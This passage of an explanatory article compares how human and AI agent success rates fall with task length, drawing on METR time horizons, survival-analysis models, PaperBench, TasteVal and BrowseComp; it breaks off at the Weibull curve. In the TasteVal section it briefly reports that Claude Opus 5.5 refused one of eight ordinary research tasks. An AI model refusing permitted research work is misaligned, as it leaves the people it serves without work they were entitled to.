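# How human success rates fall as tasks get longer, compared with AI agents

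## What does it mean to compare people and AI agents by task length?

One way to compare people and AI agents on practical work is by task length, the time a task takes a person who succeeds at it, whatever its subject. For example, a bug fix might take ten minutes and a programming project a full day. An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a control program that lets it work through many steps without help. Researchers have the agent attempt the same tasks and plot how often it succeeds at each length. People also fail at long tasks, so researchers can make the same plot for them and compare how quickly each success rate falls as tasks get longer.

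The main dataset for this comparison comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and examined how the agents' success varied with the time people took.

### The tasks and the people

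The original set had 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from sample files (56 minutes) |
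| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without altering what it does |

HCAST covers most of the range of task lengths that matters for comparing people with agents. One nine-minute task, near the short end, is to repair the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data by a factor of thirty. METR wrote the one-step SWAA tasks to have some that very early models such as GPT-2 could sometimes do.

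A baseliner is a skilled person paid to attempt a task under test conditions, and a baseline is one timed attempt, successful or not. METR's baseliners for the longer tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks they had no usable human time, so they relied on researchers' estimates.

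That last problem has grown with the dataset. Early in 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and dropped 15, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of the 31. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update. It added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer to finish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

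### Scoring and task length

A program scores every attempt. Many tasks have only a right and a wrong outcome. Others yield a score on a continuous scale, which METR converts to a pass or a fail using a threshold specific to the task. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the baseliner was also trying to reach, and METR measured how long that took. On RE-Bench, baseliners instead had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. METR then set the threshold at the average score of the runs that lasted seven to nine hours, so some of the baselines used to set a threshold fall below it.

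When several baseliners succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as the task length. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few very slow successes skew the completion times, and because it predicted the agents' results better. In a later METR note, one of the paper's main authors says that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

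Task length is still a rough measurement. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that four in five individual baseline times fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and four in five researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The calculation of task length excludes failed baselines, which probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raises agents' time horizons by 28–47%.

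A "two-hour task" is best understood as two hours' work for a capable new hire or freelancer who starts with little more than the instructions, not for somebody who knows the project. The figure doesn't refer to the agent's working time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

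### The success curve and the time horizon

The success curve is the share of attempts that succeed, plotted against task length. For each agent METR makes several attempts at every task (about eight in the original study) and fits a smooth curve through the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and h and β are numbers fitted for each agent. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, called the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, with a larger β meaning a steeper fall. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the task length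 halves the odds.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, was 15 minutes. That is about a quarter as long, which corresponds to a β of about 1 in METR's formula. The curve therefore puts the model's success rate at 80% for 15-minute tasks, 50% for one-hour tasks, about a third for two-hour tasks and about 20% for four-hour tasks.

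The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match every feature of the data. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. The formula treats such failures as nearly impossible, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. When METR replaced every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data contained more successes. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubled. Comparisons of slopes between people and agents are therefore also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks.

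Another assumption is that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. An agent whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made a much smaller advance than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

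Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes on the enlarged suite, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

### Hazard rate and half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, described these curves using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. A survival curve gives the share of cases that have not yet failed at each point. An agent's success curve is a survival curve if we assume that the agent works through a task and may fail at any point along the way. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Minutes here measure task length, the time a person would need,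 rather than the agent's running time.

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, would succeed at about a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve for the same agent gives about 20% at four hours. The constant-hazard and logistic curves differ little on short tasks, so telling them apart depends mostly on long tasks, which have the fewest human timings.

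### Task length and time allowed

Success rate can be plotted against task length or against time allowed, and the two curves are easy to confuse. The first compares different tasks and generally falls as tasks get longer. The second shows what share of people have finished a single task after one hour, two hours or a day. It can only rise or level off, because anyone who has finished by one point still counts as finished at every later point.

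METR's dataset contains the first kind. Kwa and colleagues decided against measuring the second because it would have required far more baselines per task than they could practically collect. The pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) does track results against hours worked. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script with help from one of two AI models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. There was only one task, so this result does not involve task length.

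Confusing a time horizon with the time allowed for a task matters most for the human figures. Kwa and colleagues paid baseliners for up to eight hours a task, but when they measured these people the same way as the agents, the 50% time horizon was only about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low. This means that roughly half of all baselines failed on tasks that take successful people about 90 minutes, even though the baseliners could have carried on for hours.

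### Across tasks and inside one attempt

A success curve also doesn't show when during an attempt things go wrong, because METR scores each attempt only once, at the end, and the points along the curve are different tasks. A curve that flattens at long lengths may therefore only reflect differences between the tasks. It doesn't by itself show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the first few hours of a task.

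An agent's hazard rate can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks, the treacherous ones, and 8 hours on the other half, the benign ones. It would succeed at about 58% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were constant across the whole set, that would fall to about 11% at four hours. Instead it would fall only to about 36%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the benign tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote and made the same point about people, since a pool of baseliners with different abilities would also produce a curve that flattens, even if each of them failed at a constant rate.

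Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for agents. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

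Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic success curve with β of 1 or less could arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from tasks in which the hazard rate rises during the attempt. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Repeated attempts at the same task help, but interpreting them requires assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

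Testing an assumption of this sort requires checking the work partway through. Zhao did so with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next, comparing chains of 24 steps with chains of 48 that began with the same 24. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued. Accuracy fell further for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, dropping by about 31 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain was 96 steps long. The largest part of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These tasks are artificial and differ from a day of software engineering, but they clearly show early steps getting harder because more steps follow. On a success curve, this would appear only as a steeper fall.

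For people, METR also has the time at which each failed baseline ended. This is when the person gave up or submitted an answer, which may have been hours after the mistake that caused the failure.

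## How often do skilled professionals fail at multi-hour software tasks?

A curve fitted to the results of METR's baseliners suggests that skilled professionals fail about half the time on 90-minute tasks and nearly two-thirds of the time on four-hour tasks. The evidence is much better for short tasks than for tasks that take a full working day, and METR thinks many of the failures had little to do with ability.

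### The people and the conditions

Most of METR's baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who did software engineering tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. The baseliners worked in Vivaria, a platform METR built for testing agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

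The baselines in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Almost none of that time went to the tasks that take seconds, so the other 558 baselines averaged about four and a half hours each.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took a quarter to three quarters of the time. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A "ten-minute task" may therefore contain only a few minutes of real difficulty, which matters when interpreting the success rates for short tasks.

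METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task, although many of those runs were by its own staff or under different conditions, and the success rates below exclude them. Kwa and colleagues expected that somebody with a few years' experience in the field could complete most HCAST tasks. Most of the tasks do not penalize a single mistake, though submitting an answer too early could ruin an HCAST attempt.

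### Tasks that take seconds

METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the SWAA tasks. One of these tasks is to choose which of four files is most likely to hold a password, where one file is named "credentials.txt".

The 95% success rate is slightly inflated because METR wrote 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one person failed. The 13 failures on the remaining tasks were therefore all on different tasks. If the five dropped tasks had three or four attempts each, like the others, keeping them would have lowered the success rate to between 88% and 91%.

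The rules were also lenient on some tasks. People who had to fill in a missing word of code or the answer to a sum could keep trying until they got it right or chose to skip, so a wrong first answer didn't count as a failure. They had only one try on the multiple-choice tasks.

### Two success rates for longer tasks

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful human attempts at the longer tasks, but they give two different totals for the number of attempts. In the main text, the total is 558 across HCAST and RE-Bench, a success rate of 51%. In the appendix, it is about 460 for HCAST alone, a success rate of 62%.

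The 51% figure seems to count none of the RE-Bench attempts as successes, since adding RE-Bench raises the number of attempts but not the number of successes. This is likely because RE-Bench baseliners had no target to reach. The two totals differ by about 98 attempts, which probably came from RE-Bench.

The threshold METR applied to agents is roughly the baseliners' own average score, so perhaps half of those attempts would have passed it. Counting those passes as successes would bring the success rate for all 558 baselines to about 60%, close to the rate for HCAST alone. The 51% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often people fail, and 62% is the better one.

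Even the 62% may be too low. Kwa and colleagues arrived at the 286 successes by removing failed attempts, attempts at HCAST tasks they weren't using, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. If the total of about 460 includes all of these, some of the roughly 174 removed attempts were not failures.

The figure is an average over tasks that range from one minute to 30 hours, so the same people would have had a lower success rate on a set with more long tasks. It is also a share of attempts rather than people, so we can't tell from it whether a few baseliners failed repeatedly or most of them failed occasionally.

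### Success by task length

Kwa and colleagues also plotted the baseliners' success rate against task length. The AI research group Epoch AI reads their figure as showing about 100% success on four-second tasks and about 50% on one-hour tasks, though the fitted curve crosses 50% at around an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues say that baseliners often succeed less than half the time on the longer tasks.

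METR's fitted curve for people is:

log-odds of success = 2.55 − 0.39 × log₂(t)

Here t is the task length in minutes, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At one minute, log₂(t) is zero, so the log-odds are 2.55, a success rate of 93%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.39, which cuts the odds of success by about a third. In the form of the equation used earlier for agents, the slope of the human curve corresponds to a β of about 0.56, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

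The following success rates are computed from the rounded values 2.55 and 0.39, so they may differ slightly from METR's own curve.

| Task length | Fitted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 37% |
| 8 hours | 28% |
| 16 hours | 21% |

If three of the HCAST tasks described earlier were typical of their lengths, people would succeed in about 79% of attempts at the nine-minute repair of a molecular simulation's input files. The success rate would fall to about 57% for the 56-minute data conversion and 28% for the eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

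On this curve, people reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about eight minutes or less, so their 80% time horizon is about a twelfth of their 50% time horizon. Part of this gap may come from the curve itself, which uses only two parameters to fit tasks ranging from one-second choices to projects that take days.

The rates depend on the tasks and the people as well as on task length. Epoch AI notes that people score about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks that take them a median of 112 seconds, while METR's curve gives about 90% at that length. The OSWorld tasks may be a good deal harder for their length, or the people attempting them may be less practised.

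### How few attempts support the long end

The table's figures for longer tasks are based on fewer attempts, so they are less precise than they look. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's data. According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each task, which would mean about 56 attempts in that range.

If the true success rate is about 45%, 56 attempts give a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, and 14 tasks are a small sample of the software work that takes one to four hours. The data are therefore consistent with people succeeding at a third of such tasks or at nearly 60%.

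There is hardly any evidence for tasks of eight hours or more. The original suite had 14 of them, and METR had human baselines for six. Seven of the 14 were RE-Bench tasks, which may account for most or all of those six baselines, and baseliners had no target score on RE-Bench. The enlarged suite has more than twice as many long tasks, but only five have a human baseline.

Few long tasks have a measured length, partly because people often fail them. If four people attempt an eight-hour task and each has a 28% chance of success, there is about a one in four chance that all of them fail and METR gets no successful time. At 16 hours, with a 21% chance each, this rises to nearly two in five. When everyone fails, METR has to rely on an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the task lengths in the enlarged suite are experts' estimates, used because METR had no usable measurements. In some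 of these cases, too few people had succeeded.

The eight-hour and 16-hour rows of the table are best treated as extrapolations from shorter tasks. A true success rate of 15% or 50% at eight hours would not be very surprising.

### Why the human success rates are probably too low

Kwa and colleagues distrust the human time horizon because they aimed to collect completion times from successful attempts, not to measure how often people succeed. Their payment scheme also gave participants a reason to give up early or guess, and some participants lacked the expertise their task required.

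Epoch AI argues that many real-world tasks need a success rate of 95% or more, which agents can reach only on much shorter tasks than their 50% time horizons suggest. It sees some truth in the objection that people don't reach 95% on long tasks either, but gives it little weight because so many of the human failures seem to come from boredom, interruptions or the way METR paid people.

Flawed tasks may also have caused some failures. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, together about a third of the original 170. Most of these revisions addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. A baseliner who misread a confusing instruction, or whose correct answer the scoring program rejected, would have been recorded as failing. How often this happened is unclear, and tasks that were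 easy to cheat on could have inflated the success rate instead.

Even with better pay and cleaner tasks, the results would still describe professionals who are new to the project. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both the people who maintain the code and outside baseliners. The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long, though with so few issues the exact ratios don't mean much. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81 minutes, and both got full marks. On another, a maintainer got full marks in 20 minutes, while a baseliner spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the code still needed minor changes before METR could use it.

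## How do people fare on research and search tasks that take hours or days?

Research tasks often have no natural finishing point, so their designers tend to measure how far each person got rather than set a pass mark, which would count nearly finished work as a failure. By this measure, experts keep improving their work for a day or more. Agents built on 2024 models mostly stopped improving much sooner, so people overtook them. By late 2026 the best agent was ahead of the experts for almost all of a week-long task, at least when it could check its score as it worked.

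### Eight hours to improve a score

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, the source of METR's eight-hour research tasks. In one task, the expert receives a language model with scrambled word representations and tries to restore as much as possible of its ability to predict text. In another, the expert writes prompts and supporting code to help GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, solve programming problems in Rust. The score is the share of 175 problems kept back for testing that GPT-3.5 solves.

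Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark on RE-Bench at the experts' average score, so the share of experts who pass depends on how their scores are spread. If four people score 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1, the average is 0.4 and three of them fail, although two of those three made some progress. The human pass rate on RE-Bench is therefore a poor measure of how often experts fail at a day's research.

The pass mark is more informative for agents, because an agent passes only if it matches the average expert. In March 2026, METR compared two successive Claude models on the four RE-Bench tasks that the older one sometimes failed.

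| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 runs that passed | Opus 4.6 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a useful chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best size and training length for a model from much smaller trial runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled word representations | 50% | 100% |

METR's enlarged suite contains only one other RE-Bench task, and Opus 4.5 already passed it every time. So by early 2026 an agent could match the average expert's eight-hour result in nearly every run.

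These tasks are public, so METR asked Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.6, whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR suspects that the model is simply very good at tasks that involve optimizing a score. Without the public tasks, its 50% time horizon falls from about 12 hours to about 7, and METR attributes almost all of the difference to RE-Bench.

### Two days replicating a paper

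Earlier agents had done well on research tasks only at the start. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked people and agents to replicate machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing all the code from scratch. For each of 20 papers, they worked with one of its authors to divide the replication into small criteria, with 8,316 across all the papers. An AI judge decides whether an attempt meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share met. When tested against human graders, the judge was right about 83% of the time. A perfect score is unrealistic because even the code that the papers' authors released is often incomplete or contains bugs.

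Starace and colleagues had eight people who held or were studying for a machine learning PhD try to replicate four papers, with three attempts at each. Participants were given papers they felt confident about replicating and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

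After 48 hours of logged work, people's best attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the papers. The remaining attempt on the fourth paper ended at 24 hours. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6% on the same three papers. The agent led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. People's scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still absorbing the paper. Starace and colleagues note that agents also led early and people led later in RE-Bench.

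This comparison favours people because it uses the best of three human attempts but the average of three o1 runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A typical participant would therefore have scored below 41%, but how far below is unclear because the weaker attempts stopped after a week.

Agents also lost points by stopping early. In the standard set-up, o1 often ended its run well before the time limit and averaged 13.2% across all 20 papers. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and prompted it to work in small steps, its average rose to 24.4%. Extending the time limit from 12 hours to 36 then raised the average only to 26.0%.

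Agents have since improved. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports scores of 45% to 61% for several agents on one of the 20 papers. All are above the human average of 41.4%, but papers differ in difficulty, so a result on one doesn't establish that agents are now ahead overall.

### Directing a week of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides better evidence on recent agents. It tested how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results. The eight tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or predicting people's preferences. The person or model described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use one high-end GPU for 40 hours, with a limit of 120 hours overall.

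The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each expert made one attempt, so there were about three attempts per task. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and all of them used the full GPU allowance and submitted a result. People can clearly work for much longer than METR's eight-hour limit when the arrangements encourage it.

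Jaffe and Sherburn scored each attempt on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's solution gets 1. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). It had a larger advantage in computing time, which it used about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert. At that rate, a result that took the expert 40 GPU hours would take Opus 5.5 about 17, though the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide (1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but removing that task for the experts as well hardly changed the estimate.

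As in *PaperBench*, this comparison is between a model's average run and the best of about three people, but here the model did better. Its lead over a typical expert must be even larger. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the variation among the experts as large but don't quantify it, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

The experts didn't catch up as the attempts went on. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the comparison as if every attempt had ended sooner, with cut-offs starting at 5 GPU hours. From 10 GPU hours onwards, Opus 5.5 was 2.0 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best expert. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that the experts would have pulled ahead with more GPU time.

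Better models probably explain most of the change, since o1 levelled off on both sets of tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested o1 on *TasteVal*, it again struggled to improve much on its first solution. It finished with a score of 0.22, which the best expert could match using about 7% of the computing time. The *TasteVal* tasks may also suit agents better than replicating papers does. In *TasteVal*, a reliable score usually arrives within ten minutes of finishing an experiment, whereas people and agents replicating papers never saw the marking criteria.

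Quick feedback may still matter a lot. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. Its efficiency relative to the best expert fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see their scores, so we don't know whether the model or the experts would be ahead if neither could.

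The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. A monitoring program rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposed experiments per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out details that the coding agent needed. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10. Rejected proposals used up the experts' working hours but no GPU time.

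### Longer efforts and larger budgets

People may keep an advantage on problems that others have already worked on for a long time. In a July study, METR (2026) compared people and agents by the improvement they produce per dollar on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents were better value than people only on budgets up to the low thousands of dollars. People had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest in total.

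METR didn't test the newest models, and the results on *TasteVal* were very different. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay and computing, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money.

Newer models may account for all of this difference, but the tasks differ too. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new problems, so nobody had already found the easy improvements. In the speedrun, many people had built on one another's work, so the remaining improvements were probably harder to find. A result from working for a week on a new problem may not carry over to one that a community has spent months on.

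### Searching for obscure facts

Web search leaves much less room for partial progress. Someone looking for an obscure fact may rule out dozens of possibilities and still have no answer to submit. The best-known test of this kind is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions published in 2025, whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made sure that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes and that the AI models available at the time could not answer the questions.

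*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduced 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. To qualify, the question writers first had to try ten BrowseComp questions and search for at least two hours before they could give up. They passed if they solved two, which suggests that the designers expected even capable people to fail often.

The agents' high BrowseComp scores in the same study come from several attempts at each question. With search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered about 70%. If four people each had an independent 20% chance on every question, which matches the qualifying standard for the question writers, at least one of them would succeed on 59% of the questions. People tend to fail on the same questions, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, comparing an agent's four tries with one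 person's single attempt would exaggerate the agent's lead.

Agents can also answer some BrowseComp questions from memory. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right in four tries without searching. On the new questions, no agent reached 2% without searching, and scores with search were 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both sets, so the new questions were probably no harder to research. Much of the agents' success on BrowseComp therefore seems to come from what they already know.

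In a smaller study, *K-BrowseComp* (2026), four native Korean speakers split 60 questions between them, with one attempt and up to 30 minutes for each. They ran out of time without answering 44 of the questions, so they got at most 27% right. They did better on the half of the questions that the designers had optimized to make AI models fail. Questions chosen because models get them wrong can be relatively easy for people, which makes people look stronger by comparison.

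### Why these results do not form a success curve

None of these studies shows how human success changes with task length. The pass mark on RE-Bench depends on the experts' own scores, so the benchmark can't confirm or contradict the 28% success rate that METR's fitted human curve gives for eight-hour tasks. Starace and colleagues think replicating a paper takes an expert at least several days, but their participants were still far from a full score after 48 hours. For search questions, a failed two-hour attempt shows only that the person needed more time to find the answer.

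The studies of paper replication and experiment design track progress over time within a single task, so their results are closer to curves of performance against time allowed than to curves of success rate against task length.

Turning the partial scores into passes and fails would make the result depend heavily on the pass mark. After 48 hours, the average of the best human attempts at replicating a paper would just pass with a mark of 40% but fail with a mark of 50%. Jaffe and Sherburn decided against using a time horizon for their own tasks, partly because continuous scores have no natural threshold for success. They would also have needed human attempts at tasks across the whole range of difficulty, and a single attempt cost them about $9,000.

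## Is the chance of failure per minute constant, for agents or for people?

The chance of failure per minute is probably not constant for either agents or people. Agents succeed at long tasks more often than a constant rate would imply, and METR's human baseliners do so by a wider margin. Both also fail at short tasks more often than a constant rate would imply. However, mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce this pattern by itself, so an agent's chance of failure per minute may still be constant, or even rise, during any single task.

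### A chain of steps that must all succeed

Ord derived the constant hazard rate by assuming that a task is a chain of equally long subtasks, that the agent has the same chance of getting each one right, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. If a one-hour task has twelve five-minute subtasks and the agent gets each right 94.4% of the time, it gets all twelve right about half the time (0.944 to the power 12). A two-hour task has 24 subtasks, so the chance of getting them all right falls to about a quarter.

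More generally, if each subtask takes d minutes and succeeds with probability q, a task of t minutes contains t/d subtasks, and its chance of success is:

S(t) = q^(t/d) = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the half-life. Doubling the task length squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. An hour of work carries the same risk however we divide it, whether into six ten-minute subtasks or into one 20-minute subtask and forty one-minute subtasks.

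This explains why an agent that can do a day's work won't necessarily complete a two-day task. If it succeeds at each day's work half the time, it gets through both days only a quarter of the time.

The model also implies that the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% one, since setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a half-life of 59 minutes, this predicts an 80% time horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

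Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a favourable example for a constant hazard rate, which makes the 80% time horizon about a third as long as the 50% one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reported that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones.

Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the constant-hazard curve because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He also described it as a baseline that would make departures from a constant hazard easier to notice.

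He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

The fit is only weak evidence of that. An agent would also have a constant hazard rate if it repaired nearly all of its errors but had the same small chance each minute of making one it couldn't repair. Most of METR's tasks also don't penalize a single mistake, so an agent can usually run its code, see an error and try again.

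### How far people depart from the model

Ord noticed that people's success rate falls more slowly than the constant-hazard model predicts. People succeed about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. Under a constant hazard rate, Ord expected people to succeed at 25% of three-hour tasks, half as many six-hour tasks (12.5%) and half as many again when the length reaches 12 hours (6.25%). METR's plot shows them still above 20% at that length.

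Ord's last two figures, for 6 and 12 hours, are wrong. He halved the success rate each time the length doubled, but a constant hazard rate halves it every 1.5 hours. Six hours is four half-lives and 12 hours is eight, so the model gives 6.25% and 0.4%. His own rule about squaring gives the same answer. The version on his website, updated in February 2026, still has the original figures.

| Task length | Ord's figure for a constant hazard rate | Correct figure | METR's fitted curve for people |
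|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 25% | 25% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 12.5% | 6.25% | 32% |
| 12 hours | 6.25% | 0.4% | 24% |

People's fitted success rate at 12 hours is about 60 times what the model predicts. Ord was right that people do better than predicted, but he understated the gap, since his figures suggest a rate only about four times the prediction.

METR has very few human attempts at tasks that long, though, so the 12-hour comparison relies on extrapolating the human curve. Between one and four hours, where there were perhaps 56 attempts, the two curves are too close to tell apart with confidence. At two hours, the constant-hazard model gives 40% and METR's curve gives 46%.

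The evidence from short tasks is stronger. If people's chance of failure per minute were constant, with a half-life of 1.5 hours, they would succeed at 96% of five-minute tasks and 79% of 30-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 84% and 65%. On tasks of up to 30 seconds, METR's staff failed 13 of 249 attempts. The expected number under a constant rate is less than one, even if every task had taken the full 30 seconds.

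People can make slips, such as misreading a question, on tasks of any length, and no constant failure rate per minute can account for a 5% failure rate on tasks that last seconds. People therefore depart from the constant-rate model at least as much by failing more often than it predicts on short tasks as by succeeding more often than it predicts on long ones.

Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting failed subtasks. The difference between people and agents would then reflect a real weakness of current AI. But it could also come only from pooling the results of people with different abilities, in which case it would not be evidence of that weakness.

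### Letting the hazard rate change

The Weibull curve is the next simplest option in survival analysis. It adds one number, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

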